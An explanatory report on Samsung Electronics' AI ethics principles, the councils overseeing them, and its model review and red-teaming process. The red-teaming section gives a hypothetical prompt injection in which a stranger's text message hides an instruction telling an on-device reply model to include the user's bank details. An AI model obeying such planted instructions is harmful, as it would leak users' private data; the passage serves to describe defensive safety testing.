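# Samsung Electronics' AI ethics principles and the bodies that oversee them

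## Samsung Electronics and its three AI ethics principles

Samsung Electronics is a South Korean manufacturer of consumer electronics and semiconductors, with headquarters in Suwon. Since 2019 it has had three AI ethics principles, which are published commitments to fairness, transparency and accountability in how its employees develop and use artificial intelligence. Nearly all public information about these principles comes from the company. Outsiders cannot observe how Samsung applies them, but they can read the text, which is much more strongly worded in some places than in others.

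### The company

In its latest sustainability report, Samsung Electronics (2026) lists sales of 333.6 trillion won for 2025 and a workforce of 259,149 people in 76 countries. The company's two divisions operate independently. The Device eXperience (DX) Division makes smartphones, televisions, computers, home appliances, network systems and medical equipment. The Device Solutions (DS) Division makes semiconductors, including memory chips, and runs a foundry business.

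Roh Tae-moon heads the DX division and Jun Young-hyun heads DS, and each is also a CEO of the whole company. According to *Samsung Electronics names new heads of memory, mobile businesses* (Nam, 2026), both men kept those posts in a reshuffle on 20 November 2026 but are handing the day-to-day running of the mobile and memory businesses to others. Chips earned 106.5 trillion won of the company's 107.44 trillion won profit in the third quarter of 2026.

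Samsung Electronics based its case for an ethics policy on its device business. Its *Sustainability Report 2019* (2019) said the company sold more than half a billion devices a year, all of which could carry connected AI services, and argued that ethical considerations, "including potential impacts on human rights", must be part of design from the start. The principles still fit the device business better than the chip business. Their clauses concern users, products and services, and none deals with what a customer builds using Samsung's memory chips. The principles also do not cover the whole Samsung group. In *Digital Responsibility*, the IT services affiliate Samsung SDS bases its own principles on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

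### Origins

The earliest published wording is in a press release of 7 January 2019 from CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, in which Samsung Electronics (2019) announced a "core AI philosophy" of fairness, accountability and transparency. The release explained in one sentence that Samsung would make its algorithms inclusive, treat user information and privacy as top priorities, and make it easy for consumers to understand what happens to their data. Digitec, a Swiss electronics retailer that also publishes technology news, interpreted this philosophy as a response to the privacy risks of Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. The 2019 sustainability report, published some months later, also dates the principles to CES and adds a promise of guidelines and training for employees.

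Much of today's text must be later than that. Its human rights clause cites the company's Global Human Rights Principles, whose Korean edition, Samsung Electronics' *삼성전자 인권기본원칙* (2023), is dated February 2023. An undated page on the company's American website, Samsung Electronics' *AI Ethics*, may be an intermediate version. It has nine one-line commitments and no human rights clause, and it lists employee training as something the company still plans to promote. Samsung made that training mandatory for all employees in 2024.

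### What each principle promises

On the current web page, last updated on 26 June 2026, Samsung Electronics lists three short commitments under each principle and then explains them in more detail. The page applies to "all employees".

Samsung's fairness principle commits the company to support human rights, fairness and diversity throughout the AI lifecycle, not to reinforce or propagate unfair bias, and to "endeavor" to provide AI that is easily accessible to all users. Its wording is firm on human rights, which it "will uphold", and the standards it respects include the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration and two covenants). The wording on discrimination is weaker, saying only that Samsung "will work to avoid" unequal treatment. The list of protected characteristics includes gender, ethnicity, nationality,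 income, sexual orientation and belief, but leaves age and disability under "other factors". Samsung also says it "will minimize" bias from the data collection stage, but it gives no measure of bias or threshold, so nobody could show that it had failed.

The three transparency commitments are to make users aware that they are interacting with AI, to support AI that is explainable "to the extent technically feasible", and to support the protection of users' privacy. The first is the firmest duty in the text because it has no qualifier and Samsung adds that it will notify the user that a product or service uses AI. Customers can check this by using the product, but they can't check most of the other promises that way.

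Samsung's promise to explain its AI is much weaker. The company says only that it "will try" to explain the AI's purpose, functions and limitations, as far as is technically feasible, which Samsung itself judges. It does not promise to tell users why a system gave a particular answer. The American page went further, promising AI whose "decision or recommendation" users could understand, again as far as technology allows. The current wording is firm again on personal data, stating that Samsung "collects and uses the minimum amount of data" and respects users' choices.

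Samsung's three accountability commitments, each beginning with "We strive to", are to fulfil the social responsibility of AI, make AI safe and secure, and foster a corporate culture of contributing to society through AI. The explanation is firmer where it describes existing practice. Samsung says that guidelines and training "are in place" so that employees can assess ethical issues themselves, and that it operates a security process against hacking. But it only strives to prevent risks in proportion to their level. The commitments and explanation do not include accountability in the ordinary sense, in which a named person or body must answer to somebody for what went wrong.

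The headings can therefore mislead readers looking for a particular topic. Human rights come under fairness, privacy under transparency, and safety and security under accountability. Samsung's appliance business has applied the scheme in the same way. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Home Appliance Division Obtains Korea's First 'AI Management System Certification'* gives an example of each principle for a robot vacuum cleaner that recognises objects in the home, and two of the three concern privacy and data security. For fairness, Samsung gradually widens its data, on dog breeds for instance, as the product reaches new regions. For transparency, only the user may view information on the recognised objects, and the company keeps it for no more than 24 hours. For accountability, the company uses encryption and restricts access.

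### The 2024 and 2026 versions

The web page revises Samsung Electronics' *AI Ethics Principles*, a policy from November 2024. Most of the edits only improve the English, such as changing "limits" to "limitations" and "basic rights on human life" to "fundamental rights related to human life". Samsung also shortened "AI system" to "AI" in most places. The shorter term could in theory also cover a model that is not yet part of any product, but neither version defines its terms.

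One edit changes the literal meaning of the English text. In 2024 the company promised to "strive to ensure appropriate risk", while the 2026 page says "appropriate risk prevention". This looks like a corrected translation rather than a new policy, because the Korean edition of the 2024 text, Samsung Electronics' *AI 윤리원칙*, already contained the word for prevention. The change to the line on corporate culture also looks like a translation fix, since the 2024 line was garbled in English but clear in Korean.

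Samsung made two other small changes. It dropped an opening statement that it aims to create "human-centered devices" that are safe, helpful and continuously learning, though this statement imposed no duty. It also now supports research into "diagnostic tools" for bias, where it used to refer to a "verification tool". The new term suggests looking for a problem rather than setting a test that a system must pass, but Samsung has only ever promised to support the research.

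The Korean and English versions still differ in other ways after the 2026 edit. In Korean, Samsung strives to prevent discrimination "without reasonable grounds". The English omits that condition, so its promise is broader. The Korean is stricter on impersonation, ruling out an AI system that lets users mistake it for a human. The English has Samsung "inform that AI should not represent itself as a human", which is hard to interpret. On safety, the English explanation covers "the safety and security of information", while the Korean also covers the safety of the AI system. Neither version states which language prevails.

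The more substantial revisions of 2026 are in the companion text, Samsung Electronics' *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*. In it, the supervising council has a new name and a new reporting line. Samsung had earlier promised to monitor the writing of model and data cards (standard records of how developers built a model and where a dataset came from), and now promises to provide guidelines for them.

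### LG's principles and Korea's national principles

LG, Samsung's closest Korean rival, published its AI principles on 24 August 2022, three years after CES 2019. *LG Presents 'AI Ethics Principles' for Trustworthy AI Research* (LG, 2022) lists five values, with two lines under each: humanity, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency. Human rights and safety have their own headings, and accountability has its usual meaning, since LG commits to clearly defining the roles and responsibilities of the people who develop and use its AI. LG's wording is blunter than Samsung's ("LG AI does not violate human rights"), but none of its ten lines mentions personal data or access for disabled users, both of which Samsung covers.

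The Korean government followed in August 2026 with national principles under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister who presented them, headed LG AI Research when LG announced its own principles. The official text, issued jointly by government ministries, is *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (*AI Ethics Principles of the Republic of Korea*; 관계부처 합동, 2026). It has three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles. *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (Lee, 2026) lists the seven as human-centeredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The table shows where each of the three texts covers the same matters.

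| Matter | Samsung Electronics | LG AI Research | 관계부처 합동 (national) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Fairness | Humanity | Human dignity (a value) |
| Bias and discrimination | Fairness | Fairness | Fairness and inclusiveness |
| Accessibility | Fairness | None | Fairness and inclusiveness |
| Personal data | Transparency | None | Privacy protection |
| Safety | Accountability | Safety | Safety |
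| Reliable performance | None | Safety ("robust") | Reliability |
| Human control | None | Accountability | Human-centeredness |
| Remedy for harm | None | None | Accountability |

Samsung thus covers most of the national principles under other names. Its omissions are more serious than its unusual grouping of the principles. Samsung names human autonomy among the values it respects, but it never promises that a person will be able to check, restrict or stop an AI system. Under the national principles, everyone involved with AI should make human intervention possible where necessary, and suppliers should provide the means, according to the accompanying notes. LG makes a weaker commitment than this, promising to strive for AI that operates in line with human intention.

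Samsung's AI principles also lack a provision on remedies. Under the national principles, those involved should establish who is responsible when something goes wrong and ensure that the injured person gets effective relief. Samsung's AI principles do not mention complaints, correction or compensation. Samsung Electronics' *Labor and Human Rights* records that the company released a Global Grievance Resolution Policy in 2024, and the UN Guiding Principles that it cites include access to remedy as one of their three pillars. A person harmed by a Samsung AI feature could try to argue from those documents. Samsung's AI principles are also mostly about users, while the national principles cover anyone affected by an AI system, such as a visitor filmed by somebody else's device.

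None of this makes the national principles stronger in practice, because they are voluntary and do not replace any law. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University as saying, "There are no sanctions for not following them," and an unnamed industry official as calling their contents things that AI companies "obviously need to do anyway". Choi's point applies fully to Samsung too, since the company states no consequence for breaching its own principles. Because of the two omissions, the official's remark fits Samsung's text only in part.

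### When two principles conflict

In an invented example, Samsung's engineers design a phone feature that describes the surroundings aloud to a blind user. It works tolerably on single camera images, but far better if the phone films continuously and keeps a record of the user's home, regular routes and the faces of acquaintances. Accessibility, which belongs to fairness, favours continuous filming, while data protection, which belongs to transparency, seems to favour single images.

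The principles give an engineer no order of priority and no test for weighing one against another. The verbs hint that privacy takes priority, since Samsung "endeavors" to provide accessible AI but simply "collects and uses the minimum amount of data". However, the Korean text and the English implementation page both tie that minimum to the purpose of the collection, and if the purpose is to describe the street well, continuous filming may well be the minimum. The promise to respect users' choices helps somewhat, because the blind user could decide whether to switch the recording on, but it does not help the acquaintances, who have chosen nothing. The engineer might avoid part of the problem by processing and storing everything on the phone, which would be a sensible design, although the principles do not require it.

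The Korean ministries (관계부처 합동) acknowledge that values and principles can compete. They decline to rank them in advance and recommend that the parties concerned work out a balance for the particular situation. Like Samsung's principles, this gives engineers no rule for deciding, but it does tell them to consult the people affected. Samsung's principles contain no such instruction, so whoever reviews the product inside the company makes the choice.

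## The councils and executives responsible for AI ethics

Three bodies oversee Samsung's AI ethics principles. The AI Governance Council, made up of staff from several departments, supervises the people who develop AI. The AI Strategy Council, chaired by a CEO, is the senior management body for AI. The Sustainability Committee, made up of independent directors, oversees the system on behalf of the board. Samsung's documents are inconsistent about whether serious problems are reported to the AI Strategy Council or the Sustainability Committee. The company does not name a single executive as responsible for AI ethics.

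The table summarises what Samsung discloses about each body and about the AI Strategy Groups that support them.

| Body | Members | Work | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Council | AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research, Compliance Team and others | Sets up development processes, distributes tools and guides, supervises developers | Sustainability Committee or AI Strategy Council, depending on the document |
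| AI Strategy Council | A CEO as chair, others undisclosed | Oversees AI governance and the ethics framework | Undisclosed |
| AI Strategy Groups | Staff in each business | Plan strategy and governance with the AI Strategy Team | Undisclosed |
| Sustainability Committee | All five independent directors | Approves sustainability strategy and manages related risks | Board of directors |

### The AI Governance Council

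In its 2024 policy, Samsung Electronics called the supervising body the AI Ethics Council and named two of its members, Samsung Research (the research arm of the DX Division) and the Compliance Team. On its June 2026 web page, the company calls the body the AI Governance Council and lists the AI Strategy Team first among its members. Both lists begin with "such as" and may be incomplete, so the AI Strategy Team may have belonged to the council earlier, and other departments may belong to it now.

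The "AI Ethics Council" and "AI Governance Council" in the English edition of the 2026 sustainability report are almost certainly the same body, although the report uses both names, even within one paragraph. The Korean edition, *삼성전자 지속가능경영보고서 2026* (Samsung Electronics, 2026), uses the Korean for "AI Governance Council" throughout, including the two places where the English has "AI Ethics Council". The old name probably survived in the translation by mistake. The previous year's report (Samsung Electronics, 2025) does not help to date the change, because it has no separate chapter on AI ethics and its chart of councils includes no AI body, although the 2024 policy had already described one.

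Samsung does not disclose who chairs the council, how often it meets or whether it can delay or block a product. It discloses much more about its Quality Innovation Committee, which deals with product defects. According to the Korean report, that committee meets monthly under the CEO, includes the chief financial officer, the chief technology officer and the heads of the businesses, and examines the quality risks of major new models. Samsung Electronics also states that only products that meet every item of its quality evaluation go on sale, but it makes no such statement about AI ethics. The council may have an undisclosed veto, but its published duties are to guide and supervise developers.

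### The AI Strategy Council and its staff

The AI Strategy Team runs the AI Strategy Council and does much of the practical work. In the 2026 report, Samsung Electronics says the team plans AI strategy and governance with AI Strategy Groups in each business and checks how the plans are carried out. It also follows foreign regulations and standards, and runs a joint risk management system with the Compliance Team. "Each business" should include the memory, foundry and chip design businesses, so the structure formally covers the DS Division, even though the principles are mostly about devices. Samsung does not list the groups or say who leads them.

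The team therefore plans how Samsung will use AI and checks whether the company follows its own rules in doing so. This puts well-informed people in charge of the checks, but the two jobs can conflict because the team is partly checking its own plans. The Compliance Team is the most obvious counterweight, since it has no stated role in AI strategy.

Samsung says "the CEO" chairs the AI Strategy Council but does not specify which of its two CEOs it means, and the Korean edition is no more specific. Roh Tae-moon is more likely to be the chair, because Samsung Research belongs to his division and nearly everything the company publishes on AI ethics concerns devices. Samsung has not confirmed this, and the other CEO, Jun Young-hyun, leads the chip division, which also has a stake in AI strategy.

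### The Sustainability Committee

The board created this committee in July 2021 by expanding its Governance Committee. Samsung Electronics' investor relations page *Sustainability Committee* lists Kim Jun-sung as its head and Shin Je-yoon, Heo Eun-nyeong, Cho Hye-kyung and Lee Hyuk-jae as members. Shin also chairs the board. The committee must meet at least once every half year and decides by majority vote. Its remit covers sustainability strategy and policy, shareholder returns, and any other matter that may significantly affect either and needs its attention. This is broad enough for the directors to take up an AI problem without waiting for a council to report it.

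The same page lists the committee's agenda items for 2013 to 2025, and none mentions AI. Samsung promised in its November 2024 policy to bring important AI issues to the committee, which met five times in 2025 and discussed shareholder returns, investor relations, climate, workplace safety and disclosure rules, among other subjects. The closest items to AI ethics are a July 2023 report on accessibility, which is one part of the fairness principle, and a January 2025 item on the Quality Innovation Committee.

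There is no public evidence that the committee discussed AI ethics before 2026. Its list of discussions includes subjects as specific as accessibility, so a full discussion of AI ethics would probably have had its own entry. AI was also missing from the eight "material topics" in the 2025 report, the sustainability issues that management had judged most important and reported to the committee. Perhaps no AI issue in 2025 was important enough to report, or the directors discussed one under a general heading, such as the plans for the sustainability report. The list may also contain mistakes, since its entries for July and October 2024 are identical.

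### Who hears about a serious problem

Under the 2024 policy, the AI Governance Council reports important issues to the board's committee for discussion. On the June 2026 web page, these issues go to the AI Strategy Committee (the page's name for the AI Strategy Council), and the passage no longer mentions the board. In the 2026 report, Samsung Electronics describes the board's committee and the CEO's council as jointly leading AI governance, and the AI Governance Council's key issues still go to the board's committee. Both editions of the report agree on this. The Korean edition contains figures from May 2026, so the report cannot be much older than the web page.

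A chart in the same report places the AI Governance Council below two divisional bodies, the DX Sustainability Council and the DS ESG Management Council. Each division's head leads its council, and management reports the councils' discussions to the board and its committee "as needed". The DX council met twice in 2025, in February and September.

These accounts could all be true if the council reports to the CEO's body first and some issues then go to the directors. Samsung does not describe such a procedure or say who would choose the issues. Alternatively, the company may have moved the reporting line from the board to management and left the old wording in the report. Either way, the AI Strategy Team runs the CEO's body and sits on the AI Governance Council, so the CEO's body probably learns of problems early. It is unclear whether the independent directors also hear about them.

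Suppose Samsung's engineers discover, a month before a phone goes on sale, that its call translation feature makes far more mistakes with women's voices than with men's. The body chaired by the CEO could immediately postpone the feature or assign more engineers to it. But the CEO also answers for the company's sales, and a delay would be expensive, so he would have a reason to decide the problem was tolerable.

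Independent directors have less reason to do so. According to Samsung Electronics' *Corporate Governance*, the company restricts the appointment of people who help run the business, are among its largest shareholders, have a vested interest in it or worked for it in the previous two years. Independent directors could ask the CEO to justify the decision, but they would be badly placed to make it themselves because they meet only a few times a year and depend on management for most of their information. The CEO's body is the better place to take urgent cases first, and the directors are more useful as a check on its decisions.

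The directors' committee also publishes its agendas, while the AI Strategy Council publishes nothing. If the web page is right and important issues now go no further than the CEO's council, outsiders have lost the only reporting line whose use they could check.

One other route to the board does not depend on the AI councils. The Korean report states that Samsung's compliance officer, who heads the Compliance Team, attends every meeting of the board and its Management Committee and reports important matters to the board. Since the Compliance Team sits on the AI Governance Council, the officer could raise an AI problem directly with the directors. This would work better for a problem that might break the law than for one that only conflicts with a voluntary principle.

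### The executives

According to Samsung Electronics' announcement, *삼성전자 사장단 인사* (2026), Hwang Sang-joon took over the memory business from Jun and Choi Won-joon took over the mobile business from Roh in the reshuffle of 20 November 2026. Jun is to concentrate on the foundry business and other future work in chips, and Roh on robots and other new businesses.

If Roh does chair the AI Strategy Council, this change reduces a conflict of interest in AI ethics oversight. Until the reshuffle he also ran the mobile business, so he would have been judging problems in phones he was about to launch. Choi is now directly responsible for those phones, but Roh still answers for the whole division's results. Roh also still leads the office that develops the division's robot business, where the same conflict could arise.

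Yoon Jang-hyun heads Samsung Research. Samsung Electronics (2025) announced in November 2025 that he would take this role and become chief technology officer of the DX Division. He was not among the six executives whose posts changed a year later.

Samsung's 2026 report mentions the AI Strategy Team and the Compliance Team but does not name their heads. *삼성전자 DX 인사 키워드는 '체질전환'…로봇·AI 인재 전진 배치* (박, 2026) lists executives from the legal office, the big data centre and Samsung Research who were promoted on 24 November, but does not describe any of them as leading either team. Samsung had not yet announced its reorganisation or the executives' new postings that day, according to *삼성 전자계열, 파격 대신 '안정'* (권 and 박, 2026), so the teams themselves could still change.

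Privacy and security have a clearer structure than AI ethics. In the 2026 report, Samsung Electronics states that the head of the Global Privacy Team is its chief privacy officer and the head of the Information Security Center is its chief information security officer. Each leads a company-wide committee, and Samsung regularly reports major issues in both fields to the board and senior management. The report mentions no chief officer for AI. The board therefore knows which executive to question if Samsung mishandles personal data, but responsibility for an AI feature that treats people unfairly lies with a council whose chair the public cannot identify.

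Two other Samsung companies have chief AI officers, but their role is not AI ethics oversight. *삼성, 'CAIO' 직급 신설…AX 전략 속도 낸다* (장, 2026) reports that Samsung Display and Samsung Electro-Mechanics created the post to speed up their own use of AI, a programme Samsung calls AX, or AI transformation. Both chose executives who work on applying AI to production. Samsung Electronics instead upgraded its AX team to a centre for AI transformation and process innovation, which also deals with using AI at work.

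Samsung Electronics has also given its executives a stronger incentive to use AI. 장 reports that improving AX capability was to count for 20 points in the performance review planned for October 2026, up from between two and five. The sustainability report says that executives' evaluations also include sustainability measures, and it gives compliance and product accessibility as examples, but not AI ethics. That list may be incomplete, but neither document mentions points for adopting AI responsibly.

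### The Samsung Compliance Committee

The Samsung Compliance Committee is an independent body outside the company that monitors whether Samsung businesses obey the law. It began work in February 2020. According to the Korean report, it covers eight companies: Samsung Electronics, Samsung C&T, Samsung SDI, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Samsung SDS, Samsung Life Insurance, Samsung Fire & Marine Insurance and Samsung E&A. The committee meets monthly, reviews matters such as donations and transactions between Samsung companies, and runs its own channel for reporting breaches of compliance duties.

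On 10 November 2026 the committee held a workshop on compliance in the age of AI transformation. *삼성준법감시위원회, AI 시대 준법경영 대응 방안 논의* (황, 2026) reports that about 80 people attended, including committee members and compliance officers from the Samsung companies. The chair, Lee Chan-hee, told them that companies face a great opportunity as well as legal and ethical risks, and called for compliance strategies that anticipate those risks. Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, spoke about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. He discussed cases of misuse and the importance of controlling which information the agents can access.

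Compliance staff from Samsung SDS and Samsung Electronics then gave talks on AI adoption and AI in compliance work. Two committee members spoke about leadership and managing staff. Judging by these subjects, the workshop was mainly about how Samsung's employees use AI, with little on the AI in its phones and appliances. Employees' use of AI is a compliance risk, but it is only part of what the AI ethics principles cover.

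The committee could do more about AI. It can recommend changes to the companies' compliance systems, and it could ask Samsung Electronics to clarify who hears about AI problems. Its reporting channel accepts complaints about illegal conduct, which would include a breach of the AI Basic Act, so an employee who believed that managers had ignored such a breach could report it to a body outside the company.

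The committee's published role is to give recommendations and opinions. Samsung Electronics says it prepares plans to act on them and carries those plans out faithfully, but the report mentions no power to order a change, stop a product or punish anyone. Samsung also does not include the committee in its AI reporting lines, so the AI Governance Council has no stated duty to inform it. A breach of the principles that broke no law might also fall outside the committee's remit. For example, if a phone feature produced biased results that no statute covered, the complaint could go back to the company's own councils.

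## How Samsung reviews its AI models and products

Under its published review process, Samsung keeps records of its data and models, tests the models for safety and has a red team attack them to find weaknesses. The company does not state what test results a model needs before release, and it does not publish the results. In May 2024 it joined an international pledge to set risk limits for the most advanced AI, though the pledge probably does not cover the models on its phones.

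### Data and model records

Most of Samsung's review process comes from its *AI Safety Framework*, a five-page document that the company announced in February 2025. It deals with on-device AI, which runs on the phone or appliance itself. An example would be a model that drafts replies to text messages without sending the messages to a server.

The engineers begin by specifying the data they need and assessing its quality and risks. Here they would decide which languages and age groups the sample conversations should cover, and notice that real messages contain names and addresses. They then monitor the collection, verify the data, record information about it and register the dataset, which they afterwards track with a data card.

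Samsung Electronics says on its implementation page that employees also use a self-assessment checklist to look for biased content in the data, concerning race, gender or age, for example. The company discards any data with such content and runs a feedback process to keep it from returning. Discarding data works for insults and slurs, but much bias comes from missing data. If the sample contains few messages by people over 70, the model may draft poor replies for them, and the engineers would have to collect more data because there would be nothing to discard. Discarding every insult could also leave the model unable to recognise abusive messages.

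The engineers complete a model card and a safety checklist for the model itself, and assess it against the three AI ethics principles. Samsung has standard forms for both cards but does not include them in the framework or on the web page, and it does not say who approves a completed card. The AI Strategy Team manages the process with other departments, but the term "self-assessment" suggests that developers largely judge their own data.

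### Safety evaluation and red teaming

Samsung then tests the model in four phases, which combine standard safety benchmarks with attacks by the red team.

In the planning phase, the testers meet the developers to work out what could go wrong and agree on the goals, scope and resources of the tests. For example, a stranger could send the user a text message with a hidden instruction for the reply model to include the user's bank details in its answer.

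In the next stage, analysis and design, the testers assess the model's risks, pick other models for comparison and choose public benchmarks that measure such things as toxicity, bias and truthfulness. The red team studies the system's security requirements and designs its attacks, which in this case might be several hundred messages with disguised instructions.

During evaluation and testing, the testers compare the new model's results with those of the reference models. The red team runs manual and automated tests in a separate environment so that its attacks can't disturb the live system. The developers receive interim reports and can point out where a test did not serve its purpose.

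The last phase, operation and maintenance, begins after the final report. The evaluation team plans a second assessment to check that the development team has dealt with the weaknesses. Before that assessment, the development team considers possible remedies and adopts the most suitable one. Samsung's examples are retraining the model and deploying a safer model.

This procedure is sensible, and the evaluation team checks the developers' repairs. But Samsung does not say what score counts as a failure. Comparing a new model with reference models shows only whether it is better or worse than them. If the reference models reveal bank details in one attack out of fifty, a model that does so in one out of sixty will look good, though few customers would accept it. Samsung also does not say what happens if the model fails the second assessment, or who may release a model with a known weakness.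 It does not name the benchmarks, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

Samsung Electronics says that monitoring and alert systems detect bias in running services and intervene to prevent serious violations. The company does not explain how this would work for on-device AI. Samsung would need information about users' private messages to notice that the reply model treats some users worse than others, but on-device processing is supposed to keep that information on the phone. The monitoring may apply mainly to services that run on servers.

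Samsung Electronics' 2026 sustainability report calls the safety evaluation a company-wide standard. It also lists tools for assessing a product's impact on fundamental rights, which the 2025 framework does not mention. The company does not say which products have gone through such an assessment.

### Bixby's word database and staff training

Samsung describes its controls for Bixby, its voice assistant, in more detail. The company writes a policy on sensitive words that reflects each country's laws, social ethics and consumer sentiment. Its staff keep a database of these words, on subjects including religion, nationality, race, gender and crime, and build an engine that recognises them. They test the engine with searches for sensitive words, update the database as social issues change and respond to problems that arise in use.

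A word database is quick to update and easy to test, but it can miss prejudice that contains no listed word. It might allow "People from that part of town always steal" but block a student's harmless question about religion. Consumer sentiment is also a doubtful standard for fairness. In a country where most customers dislike a religious minority, following customer sentiment could lead Samsung to make Bixby refuse to discuss that religion, even though the company's fairness principle commits it not to reinforce unfair bias. Samsung does not say whether consumer sentiment or the principle would take priority.

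Samsung also relies on mandatory AI ethics training, which covers international trends, regulation and the company's own guidelines. It has added special courses for its AI experts. Training matters more at Samsung than it would at a company with independent reviewers at every stage, because much of Samsung's process depends on employees noticing problems in their own work. In describing the courses, Samsung doesn't give their length or mention a final test.

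### The appliance business's certificate

Samsung cites one outside assessment for its AI ethics work, a 2023 certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The Korea Standards Association awarded the certificate to Samsung's home appliance business. According to The Asia Business Daily, the association examined whether the business properly managed security, fairness, transparency and the quality of data and systems, from planning through development and mass production to disposal.

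A Samsung official told the newspaper that the certificate covers "the entire management system beyond individual solutions". That is its strength, since a good system should also catch problems in future products, but the certificate is not a test result for any particular product. Fourteen types of AI appliances and services had already received a separate "AI+" certification, and the robot vacuum cleaner and the SmartThings Home Care service had been certified for reliability.

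The ISO certificate's main limitation is that it does not cover smartphones, televisions, network systems, medical equipment or any of the DS Division. A model that reads messages or edits photographs would run on a phone, and Samsung mentions no equivalent certificate for phones on its AI ethics page.

### The two Seoul promises

Samsung made two international promises on AI safety at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government lists Samsung Electronics among the 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, and the company joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge on 22 May. The Taipei Times reported the two as separate promises at the time. Samsung's 2026 report and web page mention only the Business Pledge, which the company says it fulfilled by announcing the AI Safety Framework at the Paris summit in February 2025.

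The commitments are much more demanding. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, requires each company to define the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to explain them with specific examples. A company that cannot keep a risk below its threshold must not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France.

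The pledge sets no such deadline and does not require companies to publish a framework. The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024) commits them to internal risk management, safety research, helping small businesses, training specialists and offering AI services to vulnerable groups. Samsung's framework, a five-page document on model testing, could fulfil only part of that. It therefore looks like Samsung's answer to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although the company does not mention them.

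| Matter | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge | Samsung's AI Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Throughout the lifecycle, including before release | Throughout the lifecycle, where appropriate | For each AI model |
| Published safety framework | By the Paris summit | No duty | Announced in February 2025 |
| Threshold for intolerable risk | Required | No duty | None |
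| Withholding a model | Required if risk stays above the threshold | No duty | No rule |
| Results of outside evaluations | Consider as appropriate | Consider where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Safety incidents | No specific duty | Monitor and respond | No procedure described |
| Identifying AI-generated content | Develop and deploy mechanisms | Work towards methods such as watermarks | Not mentioned |

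Samsung has done other work on the pledge. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety* reports that Samsung and five other Korean signatories described their progress, including their risk management plans and internal governance, at a government conference in November 2024. The framework is a reasonable contribution by the standard of the pledge, but it lacks the central element of the commitments because Samsung names no risk that would make it withhold a model.

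### Does a device maker need a threshold?

Samsung could reply that it wrote the framework for phones and appliances. The commitments partly support this, because they apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model small enough to run on a phone or appliance is unlikely to meet that definition. If Samsung has no frontier models, it may not have broken its promise by leaving out thresholds.

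However, Samsung signed the commitments and has not stated in its framework that they cover none of its models. The company also develops Samsung Gauss, an in-house AI platform for its staff, which a framework for on-device AI may not cover. Samsung has not published enough about Gauss for outsiders to judge how close it comes to the definition.

The reply also doesn't explain why Samsung has no release threshold of any kind. The commitments let companies base thresholds on the setting in which people use a model, so a threshold doesn't have to concern catastrophes. For the reply model, Samsung could refuse release if the red team extracted private details in more than one attack out of ten thousand. Its quality evaluation already works in a similar way, and such limits should be familiar to a consumer electronics company.

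### ChatGPT at work

Samsung's principles cover employees who use AI as well as those who develop it. In spring 2023, the DS Division allowed its staff to use ChatGPT. Jeong (2023) reported that employees leaked confidential information three times within the next 20 days. Two leaks concerned chipmaking equipment, and the third concerned the contents of a meeting. Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* that one employee had uploaded source code to fix a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting to get the minutes written.

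As an emergency measure, Samsung limited each question to 1,024 bytes, about 340 Korean characters in the usual encoding. This made it harder to upload a whole program, but a short secret would still fit. On 1 May, Samsung banned generative AI tools. The Japan Times (2023) reported Samsung's concern that outside companies would store the data on their own servers, where Samsung could not easily delete it and other users might see it. In an internal survey that April, 65% of respondents had called these services a security risk. Employees who broke the security rules faced penalties up to dismissal. Samsung later described the ban as temporary.

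The restrictions lasted about three years. The DX Division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its staff on 12 June 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). About 2,500 employees had tried the services beforehand, and Digital Today reported that Samsung would give access only to employees who had completed security training. The company also plans to refine its policies for different kinds of jobs (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 12일부터 챗GPT·제미나이·클로드 도입...AX 본격화*).

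The chip division had no date for its own rollout at that point. Eleven days later, Lee (2026), in *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer*, reported a deal that covers all employees in Korea and DX staff worldwide, so it includes the Korean staff of the division where the leaks happened. The business version of ChatGPT should reduce the risk of another leak, because OpenAI had said in 2023 that it would not train on business subscribers' conversations by default. OpenAI also lists access management and security controls among the product's features.

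The AI ethics principles played no visible part in Samsung's handling of the leaks. The principles mainly protect users, and the leaked material belonged to Samsung, not its customers. Samsung's managers treated the leaks as a security matter, for which they already had rules and penalties. That was probably the right choice, but it leaves much weaker protection against the other risks of using AI at work than against leaks of company secrets.

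Codex, one of the OpenAI tools in the deal, lets employees without programming skills build internal applications. Someone in the personnel department could use it to build a program that ranks job applicants, and it might rate women lower than equally qualified men. The security controls would not block the program, because no secret would leave the company. The framework's tests would not clearly apply either, because the program would not run as on-device AI in a Samsung product. The fairness principle would forbid the result, but enforcing it would depend on the employee remembering the training or a colleague noticing the problem.

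### What Samsung and LG publish

Samsung's 2026 report and AI ethics pages contain no completed model card or data card and no results from benchmarks or the red team. They also do not state how many models the company reviewed, or how many products it changed, delayed or stopped as a result. Samsung Electronics does count some of its reviews, and says in the report that its privacy staff gave advice on 8,897 cases in 2025.

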